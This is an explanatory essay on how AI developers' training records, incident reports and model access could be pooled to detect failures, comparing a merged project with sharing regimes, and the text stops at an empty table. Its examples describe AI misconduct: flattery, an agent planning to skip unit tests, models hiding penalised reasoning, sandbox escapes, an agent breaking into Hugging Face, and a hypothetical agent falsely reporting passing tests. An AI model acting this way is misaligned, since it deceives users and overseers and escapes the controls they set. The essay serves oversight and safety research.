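# Pooled training data, incident records and frontier model access as aids to finding AI failures

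## What AI developers record, and who can see it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, train models at or near the highest current capability. Each keeps a large private archive of the data it trained its models on, the code that scored their answers, and logs of what the models went on to do, but sees little of what its rivals keep. Models sometimes develop faults that nobody intended, such as flattering users, cheating on tests or taking actions that their operators had ruled out. The evidence of how a fault arose is usually in one company's files, so two companies whose models have the same fault may not know that they share it.

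Aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal systems for collecting reports of accidents and near misses. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators in these fields use the reports to explain single cases and to look for patterns across many. AI has only the beginnings of such a system, and people who want to expand it disagree about who should hold the records.

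### One model, from first training to public release

Work on a model begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs trillions of words of text and code through a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next word well. The run can last for months. It leaves behind the data, the filters used to clean it, the settings of the run, a log of the network's errors over time, and a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, which engineers can use to find roughly when a behaviour first appeared. Faults can start at this stage, and Ezell and colleagues list poisoned, unrepresentative and false data among the causes of incidents. Outsiders can sometimes spot traces of the training data in a finished model's output, but only if they recognise the text. The New York Times, for example, found that one of OpenAI's GPT models could reproduce many of its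 articles.

A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score may come from human raters, another model, or reward code, which is a program that checks, for example, whether software the model wrote passes its tests. This stage adds the tasks, reward code, ratings and a very large number of transcripts to the training record, which is the complete documentation of how the model was made. A transcript is the full record of one run: the inputs, actions, outputs and chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

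Scores can reward the wrong behaviour. Users may give good marks to answers that agree with them, and training on those marks pushes a model toward flattery. Chains of thought help to catch faults of this kind. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code. The same researchers who reported this also found that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the bad behaviour rather than stop it. Anyone reading transcripts therefore needs to know whether the developer ever penalised the model this way, which only the training record can show.

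Testers next examine the model's abilities, its dangerous knowledge, and its conduct as an agent, when it carries out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. They usually run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and keep the scores, transcripts and network logs. Often, no one outside the company sees anything before this stage. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI bring in small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and that critics ask why they do not use established cybersecurity firms. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because there was so much data. A company can therefore hold the transcript of a failure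 without anyone having read it.

Staff also use new models in their own work, much of it coding, and the company can check this use for problems with automatic monitors. IT Brief UK summarised OpenAI's account of one such monitor, which covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, or roughly one for every few tens of thousands of runs. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed the cases. The company said the monitor had also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but the monitor and the employee reports are both internal to OpenAI, and comparing them would not reveal a fault that both missed.

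When a developer releases a model to the public, it adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies each conversation, and often scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. Either can cause problems without any change to the weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to the system prompt. Records are also split up at this stage, because the developer has conversation logs and user complaints, while a business that builds a product on the model has the logs of its own tools. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, expect knowledge of AI incidents to be spread across many parties for this reason, and suggest collecting reports from several of them.

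Practice varies between companies, but the usual pattern of access looks like this:

| Stage | Main records | Who normally sees them | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data, filters, settings, error logs, checkpoints | The training team and a few colleagues | A general description of the data, if that |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, reward code, ratings, transcripts | The training team; safety staff who ask | An occasional research paper |
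| Testing | Scores, transcripts, sandbox logs | Testing and safety teams; outside evaluators, for the part the developer opens to them | Selected results |
| Internal use | Transcripts, monitor alerts, employee reports | Safety and security teams | What the company chooses to publish |
| Public use | Conversation logs, complaints, tool logs | Support and misuse teams; business customers, for their own products | Screenshots, news stories, entries in public databases |

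The main public documents are model cards and system cards, in which a developer describes a model's intended uses and limitations. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the adoption of these cards uneven.

Regulators hardly appear in the table because they normally get reports, not raw records. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the four companies named above. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a generally one-way notice that a company sends to an authority once an event meets set criteria. The authority learns that an incident happened, but it doesn't get the transcripts or the reward code unless it asks for them and has the power to require them.

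All of this assumes that somebody kept the records. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, urges organisations to map their training pipelines, data flows and feedback loops before an incident. His experience is with cloud customers rather than frontier developers, but the advice applies to both, because nobody can pool logs that a company deleted or never recorded. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers, and the businesses that deploy their models, keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can examine them.

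### Incidents and near misses

In the broadest common use, an incident is an event in which an AI system did harm or broke limits set by its operator, and a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Laws, agencies and researchers define these terms differently, and Wei and Heim found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Their own working definition counts near misses as incidents. It covers events that caused real-world harm, which they call "harm events", and events that could have caused harm but did not, which they call near misses.

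The US government took another route in October 2026, after a summer in which several developers disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. Its document uses new vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" or "SI", though some still use the old term as well. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. The term therefore covers simple forecasting software as well as frontier models, and does not mean a machine cleverer than people.

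The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary list of ten practices. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed. The actions need not cause harm or affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an occurrence that stopped short of such an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

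The two definitions classify some cases very differently. Suppose an agent under test escapes its sandbox, reads a few files on a company server and does no damage. US agencies would count this as a control incident if the breach is significant, but for Wei and Heim it is a near miss at most. The $25.6 million fraud that Wei and Heim mention, which criminals carried out with the help of AI, did cause harm, but it was not a control incident if the system did what the fraudsters told it to do. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in an email also falls outside the federal definition, because NIST, NSA and CISA consider an agent that obeys an attacker to be following instructions. Ezell and colleagues, by contrast, use this kind of attack as a leading example of an agent incident.

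Even one agency can change how it uses "incident" within weeks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an early November bulletin, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. "Hazard" is also used inconsistently. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes widely used AI definitions, defines a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, whereas Wei and Heim use the word for a flaw in the system itself, before anything has happened.

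Differing definitions of an incident make companies hard to compare. A developer that logs every sandbox breach will look worse than one that logs only injuries and losses, even if their models behave identically. Near misses are the most likely to be left out. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that many anomalies and near misses will fall below the threshold for a formal report, and recommends that companies share those with each other voluntarily. This reflects a reasonable worry that too many trivial reports would obscure the serious ones, but it lets companies decide whether to share early warnings.

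### Three kinds of material to pool

Proposals to "share safety data" often run together training records, incident records and access to the models themselves. They answer different questions.

Training records can help explain why a fault arose. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version was overly flattering. OpenAI's best account was that several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model flattering when combined. An outsider with only the flattering answers could hardly have guessed at that combination, but even with complete training records, OpenAI couldn't prove it was the cause. Ezell and colleagues take the case as a sign of how little anyone yet understands about how training choices produce behaviour. Records from a second company that had made some of the same changes might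 have helped narrow down the cause.

Incident records help show how often and where a fault occurs. An oddity in one transcript may be a fluke, but if it also appears in models from three developers, it is a failure pattern, a fault that recurs in a way that suggests a common cause. To calculate a rate, an analyst also needs the number of runs without trouble, which public collections rarely include. The best-known collections, such as the AI Incident Database, depend on voluntary public submissions, and Wei and Heim note that most of that database's top contributors come from civil society rather than the industry. Ezell and colleagues observe that because reporting is voluntary, entries usually leave out sensitive details such as the chain of thought. Readers therefore seldom learn what led up to an agent's actions.

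Model access means what a researcher is allowed to do with a model, from sending it questions to inspecting its weights, and it affects whether anyone can reproduce the fault. An investigator with a working copy can repeat the prompt a thousand times, remove one tool or one line of the system prompt, and see if the behaviour goes away. If she also has checkpoints and enough computing power, she could retrain the model with a single change undone. In the GPT-4o case, that would have been the direct way to test OpenAI's explanation.

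None of the three can replace the others. A shared incident database could show that agents from several companies delete files they should have left alone, without showing which reward trained them to do so. A researcher with full use of one model can study its faults closely but cannot tell whether a rival's model shares them. The risks of sharing also differ. Reward code and training data are central to a company's commercial advantage, and conversation logs contain users' private information, while a short description of an incident risks mainly embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Companies might well share the descriptions first and the reward code last, regardless of what investigators most need.

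People disagree about how to bring the material together. Some favour a single project, in which one organisation takes over frontier development from several. They think people will find failure patterns only if the same team can open every record and run every model. Others favour a sharing regime, and think separate developers can get most of that benefit by giving safety records to each other, or to a common body, under agreed rules. A third group puts more faith in competition and outside scrutiny, and expects rivals, independent researchers and journalists to find faults that a sole owner would miss or keep quiet about.

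## The case for one project that holds every record

Most people who propose a single project want to stop companies from racing each other, or to keep powerful models away from thieves and hostile states. They seldom spell out the argument that one organisation would also be better at finding faults, so the five premises below reconstruct it from remarks in several proposals, as strongly as those remarks allow.

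1. Some failures are too rare, or too scattered across companies, for any one developer to recognise as a pattern.
2. Finding the cause of a failure often means comparing models that different teams trained in different ways.
3. Competing developers have commercial and legal reasons to withhold the records that such a comparison requires.
4. A single owner of all the models and records has no company boundary in the way, and no rival to hide anything from.
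5. A merged project could assign part of its combined computing power, or compute, to safety work.

The conclusion is that a single project would find and explain failures that separate developers miss.

The claims about rarity and comparison are the easiest to accept. More runs give more chances of catching a rare fault, though the gain depends on how rare it is. The claim about causes is harder to accept, since OpenAI could not determine from its own records what had made GPT-4o flattering.

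Companies also have real reasons to withhold records, including guarding trade secrets, avoiding lawsuits and complying with competition law. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, notes that antitrust law has no exception for safety, so he suspects that companies would need special government permission for parts of a joint project. Most of these reasons lose their force inside one organisation, where no competitor learns from the disclosure and a manager can order one team to open its files to another.

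### How an analyst might trace one fault

Suppose a single project has taken over four companies and still runs each company's family of models, named Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. An analyst on the project's safety team reads an Alder transcript in which an agent tells a user that its new code passed every test, but the tool log shows that the agent never ran the tests.

She first has to find out whether this is a fluke. Searching the incident files helps little, because the old companies filed such cases under different names. Birch's staff called them hallucinations, and Cedar's put them with customer complaints. So she writes a small program that finds transcripts where the agent reports that tests passed but the log contains no test run, and she runs it on all four archives. Say it finds about 40 cases per 100,000 coding runs in Alder, Birch and Cedar, and two in Dogwood.

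The gap might come from the customers or the tools rather than the models, so she collects tasks on which the fault has occurred and runs all four models on them many times with the same tools and system prompt. Dogwood still does much better. Next she runs old checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage. In the three affected families, the fault is rare at first and then its rate climbs quickly, so she looks up what each team changed just before the climb and whether Dogwood's team ever made the same changes.

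| Family | Bought tasks from one particular supplier | Scored the agent's written summary of its work | Tightened the time limit | False test reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Common |
| Birch | Yes | Yes | No | Common |
| Cedar | No | Yes | Yes | Common |
| Dogwood | Yes | No | Yes | Rare |

Alder's records alone would have left three possible causes: the tighter time limit, the supplier's tasks and the scoring of written summaries. Birch has the fault without the tighter time limit, and Cedar has it without the supplier's tasks. Dogwood had both the time limit and the tasks but rarely shows the fault. That leaves the scoring of written summaries, which is a plausible cause because an agent scored on what it writes about its work can score as well by claiming a pass as by getting one.

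Four families will differ in hundreds of ways that the table leaves out, so this is only a lead. To test it, she takes an Alder checkpoint from before the climb and continues training it twice, once with the original reward code and once with a version that checks the tool log. She repeats the pair several times because training involves chance. She then adds the summary-based score to Dogwood's training to see whether the fault appears. If both experiments come out as she expects, she has good evidence of the cause and can look for other tasks that the teams scored in the same way.

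To do this work she needs permission to see and use a great deal:

- transcripts from every family, with chains of thought and tool logs, including the uneventful runs;
- incident files, employee reports and complaints, including cases that staff dismissed;
- tasks, ratings and reward code, with the date of each change and the names of suppliers;
- the sources of the training data, and in particular whether one family learned from another's outputs, since a fault could spread that way;
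- any record of a team penalising models for their reasoning;
- the system prompt and scaffolding behind each transcript;
- checkpoints, with the right to run and retrain them and enough compute to do it.

She must also be able to question the engineers who made the changes, because logs often omit the reason. An analyst at one of the four old companies could have had all this for one family and almost none of it for the other three.

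### Which premises the conclusion needs

The analyst needed only transcripts from several model families to discover that the false test reports were a pattern. She then found a likely cause by comparing the training changes. She needed a lot of compute only at the end, when she retrained the models. A project with little compute to spare for safety would still have found the pattern and a likely cause.

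So the claim that a single project would *detect* more failures than today's companies do depends on three of the premises: failures are scattered, companies withhold records, and a single owner would not withhold them. The claim that it would *explain* those failures also depends on the premise about comparing models and, in hard cases, the premise about compute.

Neither claim shows that the companies ought to merge, because an investigator with the legal power to demand the same records from four separate companies could do the same work. To prefer a merger, one must also assume that no contract or law would get her the records quickly and completely enough. The case for a merger depends mostly on this assumption about what rules can achieve, which the five premises don't cover.

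Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants AI companies to be open about their work without merging. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his "Plan A", a US–China deal under which data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while those that serve customers stayed private. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI. He told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups can check their work. That would give the analyst most of her list, but she would need further permission to run or retrain the models.

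Getting compute does not require a merger either. The 2023 paper *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes an international "AI Safety Project" modelled on large scientific collaborations. The project would have substantial compute of its own and get access to models through agreements with the leading developers, who would remain separate.

The analyst also benefited from having four model families built by separate companies, because she could compare the results of their different choices. If the project went on to train a single model with a single scoring scheme, it would lose this evidence as the old families went out of use. Supporters of a single project should therefore want several teams inside it to keep training models in different ways, even though each team would have less compute.

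### What the proposals say about information

Brundage comes closest to making the error-finding argument explicitly. He would like companies and countries to merge their frontier work in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many states fund together. One of his reasons is that the best safety and security people are spread across rival projects, so each helps only one, and the rivals keep secrets to protect their position. He wants "everyone checking everyone's homework", with companies red-teaming each other's models (attacking them on purpose to expose faults) and using pooled compute to automate more of that work.

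In Brundage's plan, however, most of this checking comes before the companies combine their capabilities. They would pool algorithms and compute only in the next step, to scale up one system or a small number of them. Much of the gain in finding faults would therefore come while the companies still had their own models, and might not depend on the merger at all. Brundage also suggests trying internal segmentation, in which different groups would hold different algorithmic secrets so that one leaker could not reveal everything. The secrets he lists include reinforcement learning methods, which the analyst had to compare. He concedes that segmentation could go too far, for instance by making it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

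The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) that an international research organisation has the "greatest odds of detecting AI risks", because its members could pool data, compute and expertise that are scarce in any one country. This is a different kind of body from a single project that holds every record, and it would study risks without taking over frontier development. Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, and prefers something like the UN's climate panel, which periodically brings experts together to assess the evidence.

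Of the proposals, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes furthest towards a sole owner. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. Its staff would watch training constantly and stop it if they saw signs of dangerous capabilities, because a model could improve rapidly during training and an audit afterwards might come too late. That risk is a good argument for giving investigators live training records.

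Security rules would work against this pooling. The consortium's scientists would work "on a compartmentalized basis" and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. An analyst cleared for Alder might not be cleared for Birch, and the merger would then have replaced a barrier between companies with one inside the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. As an alternative to a single site, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, which would also preserve some of the variety needed for comparison.

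The philosopher William MacAskill offers the most detailed recent plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, which several governments set up to run communications satellites. Nine founding countries, with the United States holding 52% of the votes, would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen and contract the work to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

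MacAskill's main reasons are that a monopoly could slow down at a dangerous moment, even if only for a few months, and protect its models more easily, and that shared government would keep any one country from controlling the result. A few months would be enough for the analyst's experiments, but whether she could start them would depend on the contracts. If three companies did the work and each kept its own training records, the project would formally be a monopoly, but the old barriers between companies' records would remain. MacAskill would also encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the founding members, two thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. If the project applied that rule strictly to old checkpoints, routine comparisons would be very slow.

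Other writers treat better safety as a likely by-product of consolidation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests, in a chapter on joint megaprojects, that it may be relatively efficient to ensure safety and security when much of frontier development happens in one international institution. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a global project as one condition for relaxing a future treaty limit on compute. Rivals who say they would like to spend more on safety could then do so without being overtaken. But Finke adds that the project "only indirectly addresses risks from AI development", by freeing resources for research. This supports the premise about compute, but someone would still have to decide to use that compute for safety. Under MacAskill's plan, a good part of it would go into larger training runs.

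Some plans with similar names have other aims. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the two countries should back one leading lab so that they stop racing for supremacy. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) looks to the high-containment laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and discusses how to protect proprietary research and prevent leaks. The European "CERN for AI" that Pataki, Reddel and colleagues propose would pool the EU's resources to build trustworthy models, adding a developer without removing existing ones. A later blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind that proposal, includes tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology, and these, like the joint international lab's safeguards, mostly limit who can see the records.

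### Getting information to move inside one project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) seems to weaken the premise that a single owner faces no barriers to sharing information. The report takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but describes seven features meant to make such a project safer. The first is "information escalation", a set of rules for getting warnings from technical staff to the people in charge.

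Technical teams would report regularly, for example every quarter, and also whenever they increased the effective compute behind a model by a set amount or it showed a capability on an agreed list. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, the system US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Staff who thought their managers were wrong could take the dispute to an expert panel, using a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous. They would have legal protection as whistleblowers.

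Such elaborate arrangements would be unnecessary if information flowed freely within a single employer. They also mainly pass information upwards, whereas the analyst needed it from another team, Birch's, which had seen the same fault and called it something else. Hastings-Woodhouse does recommend that the project's safety research teams meet regularly to discuss results, but meetings would not have turned up a fault that one group had filed as a hallucination and another as a complaint. For that, the project would also need common definitions, a searchable archive, and a right for analysts to open other teams' files. A single owner could order all of this more easily than a regulator could, but it would not happen automatically.

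### Whether Hadshar and Davidson weigh the argument

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) is one of the fullest comparisons of one project with several. Its summary table covers racing between Western projects, racing with China, concentration of power, and information security, but not pooled failure records. Hadshar and Davidson discuss merging compute as a way to speed up American development and lengthen the lead over China, which might later leave time to pause.

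Hadshar and Davidson come closest to the question of finding faults when they argue against a single project. Competing companies, they say, have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research, and a single project would leave fewer outsiders with the skill and incentive to expose malpractice. They tentatively conclude that centralisation would do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate power, but they stress their uncertainty.

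The omission matters somewhat. They think how centralisation affects the risk of an AI takeover depends largely on racing. If pooled records made it easier to catch models that pursue the wrong goals, that would be a separate point in favour of one project, to be weighed against the loss of rivals' scrutiny. It probably would not reverse their conclusion by itself, since companies could also pool records without merging.

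### One body for pretraining, many firms afterwards

Hadshar and Davidson also mention an intermediate scheme, in which one central body would do all the frontier pretraining, along with safety testing, and would have to share models close to the best available with a number of private companies. The companies would train these models further for particular uses and sell access to them. In a more detailed version, more than five firms would compete to turn the central body's models into products. Beyond pretraining, the central body could do only the training it needed for its tests and its own research agents. The scheme is meant to end the race to pretrain bigger models without giving one organisation control of everything people do with AI.

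The scheme would split the training record at the end of pretraining. The central body would hold the data, filters and checkpoints of the base models, and the firms would hold most of the reward code, ratings and user conversations. This would make some faults easier to trace. If every firm's product had the same fault, investigators would look first at the base model they shared, and if only one firm's product had it, they would look at what that firm had done to the model. Comparisons between firms would also be cleaner, because the firms could all start from the same weights. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood differed in their pretraining as well as in the changes the analyst examined.

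But the false test reports came from reward code, and under this scheme competing firms would own much of that code and have the same reasons to withhold it as companies have now. The analyst would have every pretraining record, but nothing to compare them with unless the central body trained several base models. She would still depend on rules that made the firms share records of the later training, where comparison would be most useful.

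## The case for separate developers that share records and face outside scrutiny

Rules of that kind might make a merger unnecessary. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood could stay with four separate companies, and the analyst could still do much of her work if each company had to keep certain records, report certain faults and answer certain questions. Many opponents of a single project want rules like these. Others oppose a single project because they expect rivals, independent researchers and journalists to search harder for a company's faults than the company itself would. Some writers make both arguments, although wide sharing could weaken the rivalry between companies.

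### What to report, and how soon

Companies can share only the records they have kept. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 report by Zaheed Kara for the research non-profit GovAI, recommends that lawmakers specify which data frontier developers must preserve. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer documents if they expect them to end up in court. Without a duty to keep records, a duty to report could therefore leave investigators with less than they have now.

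Kara also asks for more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI revealed that its own models, which were being tested at the time, were responsible.

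Two more of Kara's recommendations would also require companies to report near misses and anything that goes wrong in training, testing or internal use. Figures from medicine suggest how much a rule limited to harmful events would leave out, though nobody knows whether the proportions are similar in AI. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

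The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels. It warns that companies will hold back in a sharing forum if what they say there can trigger a legal duty to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a compromise in which a wide range of events require a short, quick report and only a few serious ones require a long report. Their test is whether an event would change what the government or the public believes about the risks, for instance because the behaviour was unexpected or a safeguard failed.

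Even this wide test would probably miss the false test reports in Alder. Each one looks trivial, and they were interesting only because of their number and the contrast with Dogwood. A sharing regime therefore needs counts of common, minor faults as well as reports of striking ones.

Lawmakers also have to define reportable events tightly. Some American states once exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. According to research that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

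The proposals mostly agree on timing. Wei and Heim favour a brief notice soon after a company discovers a severe incident, with details to follow. Arnold and Llerena would add periodic reports for less urgent matters, so that companies don't rush their assessments before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause. That objection is fair, since OpenAI never established for certain why GPT-4o became so flattering. Rivals could be making the same mistake at the same time, so they may need a warning much sooner than they need an explanation.

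### Who receives the reports

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems by seven features: their purpose, who reports and who receives, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether the law requires a report, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what the recipient does next. Purpose affects most of the others. A system's purpose can be to learn from faults or to hold someone responsible for them, but few systems do both, since companies are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that might fine them.

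The two purposes may therefore need separate systems. Regulators usually run compulsory reporting systems, but agencies that cannot punish anyone tend to win more trust. The usual model is aviation's confidential reporting scheme, which NASA runs instead of the aviation regulator. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes prefer not to ask for reports that might make the regulators themselves look bad.

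One candidate for helping developers learn from each other's failures is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. Finance, energy and healthcare have them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important priority for AI security. Gekker and colleagues write that a failure one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens to them.

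Their proposed AI centre would handle incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and faults peculiar to AI, and have its own professional staff. Members would pay fees and might have to report incidents in return for access, so that nobody could collect warnings without contributing any. The centre would also need people who understand both machine learning and security, who are scarce. In the United States, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that officials were still discussing such a centre and had no date for it.

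An ISAC mostly passes on what its members choose to tell it. Outsiders who find a fault must first work out whom to tell. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even where several models could plausibly have the same flaw, so a researcher who wants every developer to know must fill in a separate form for each.

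FLARE-AI is their open-source alternative. A reporter answers at least six questions, and the software turns the answers into a report that computers can read and sort. If the report names a particular model, the software suggests which developer, security agencies and incident databases should receive it, and the reporter can send it to all of them at once. Several of these organisations have promised to connect their systems.

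A common format would have helped the analyst find Birch's and Cedar's cases, though perhaps not all of them, because two people can still categorize the same fault differently. FLARE-AI also depends on what people notice in AI systems they can use, so it would not give her reward code or checkpoints.

Rivals can exchange warnings without being friendly. In *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (Associated Press, 2026), the US Treasury secretary describes an American proposal for the US and Chinese governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, though few people expect the two countries to merge their AI projects soon.

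### Protection for those who report

A company that admits a fault may face a lawsuit, a fine, bad publicity or a competitor who exploits the news. Kara recommends trying out safe harbours, which are promises, within stated limits, not to use a report made in good faith to punish the reporter. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

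*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Brass and colleagues, combines such protection with pressure to report in good faith. Under a voluntary scheme, developers would pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. Under a compulsory scheme, the law would protect honest reports and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, which independent auditors would help detect.

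Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing developers' names from damaging reports. This is hard when only a handful of companies train frontier models, because a description of the product, the size of the training run or the date of an update could identify the company to anyone in the industry. Anonymity is probably more useful to an employee who bypasses a manager to report a problem, but only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed offer it.

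Sharing records can also raise competition law concerns, because companies that discuss their products in private can look like a cartel. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says a 2015 cybersecurity law gave companies the confidence to share threat intelligence by protecting them from liability and antitrust claims. That law was close to expiring by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It covers cyber threats, so it probably wouldn't protect two companies discussing why their models flatter people.

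Protection does not guarantee that companies will join. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, since they compete fiercely and already withhold details of their models and training data. This favours requiring developers to share a minimum and letting them share more voluntarily.

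### Getting the lessons back

Reports can't help anyone outside an agency unless the agency shares them. Arnold and Llerena complain that some American state laws restrict what agencies can pass on about companies' internal use of AI, even to officials better placed to act. Under Kara's remaining recommendations, independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses after they were reported. Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that the developers had made them, and the whole industry would hear the lessons.

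Independent investigation matters most where people disagree about the cause. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent testing failures at frontier companies on faulty test environments, and thinks the companies could have prevented them by following years-old cybersecurity standards. If he is right, other developers should build better sandboxes. But if training gave the models an unusually strong tendency to get around obstacles, a better sandbox would hide the problem. Arnold and Llerena list what an investigator would need to know about the Hugging Face breach to tell which explanation is right, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the models' instructions and incentives were, and how the models differed from the ones on sale. Rivals could use the answers, but under a purely voluntary system OpenAI would decide whether to share them.

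### A federated query, step by step

Answering some questions requires figures from every company, but no company will hand over the records that contain them. With a federated query, an analyst sends the same question to each company, which runs it privately on its own records and returns only the result. US drug regulators already study medical records in a similar way.

A safety body might want to know how often a grader, meaning whatever scores a model's attempts, has seen the model's reasoning during training. A grader that can see the chain of thought may teach the model to hide bad behaviour, as penalties for bad reasoning can.

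1. The body defines the count. It has to settle what one training run is, and whether a run counts if the grader saw only a summary of the reasoning, or saw it on a few tasks because of a bug.
2. Each company supplies mock records, which have the same structure as the real ones but invented contents. The analyst uses them to write and test a program. EleutherAI, an AI research group, describes a trial in which an outside evaluator prepared a query on private training data in this way.
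3. Staff at each company check that the program does only what the analyst says it does, and run it on their own servers.
4. The program returns three numbers: all the runs, those in which a grader saw the reasoning, and those for which the logs cannot settle the matter.
5. The body adds up the numbers, using a method that keeps each company's own figures secret if the companies insist.

The companies can do the addition in the last step without revealing their individual counts to anyone. If Cedar's count is 11, its computer splits this into four random-looking numbers, such as 40, −52, 7 and 16, keeps one and sends one to each of the other companies. The others do the same. Each company then adds up the four numbers it holds and announces the sum, and the four sums add up to the true total. *Can One Safety Loop Guard Them All?* (2025) describes a more elaborate version for survival statistics,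 in which each site encrypts its counts, the system combines them, and a little random noise goes into the published result to protect individuals.

The results might look like this:

| Company | Training runs | Grader saw the reasoning | Logs cannot show |
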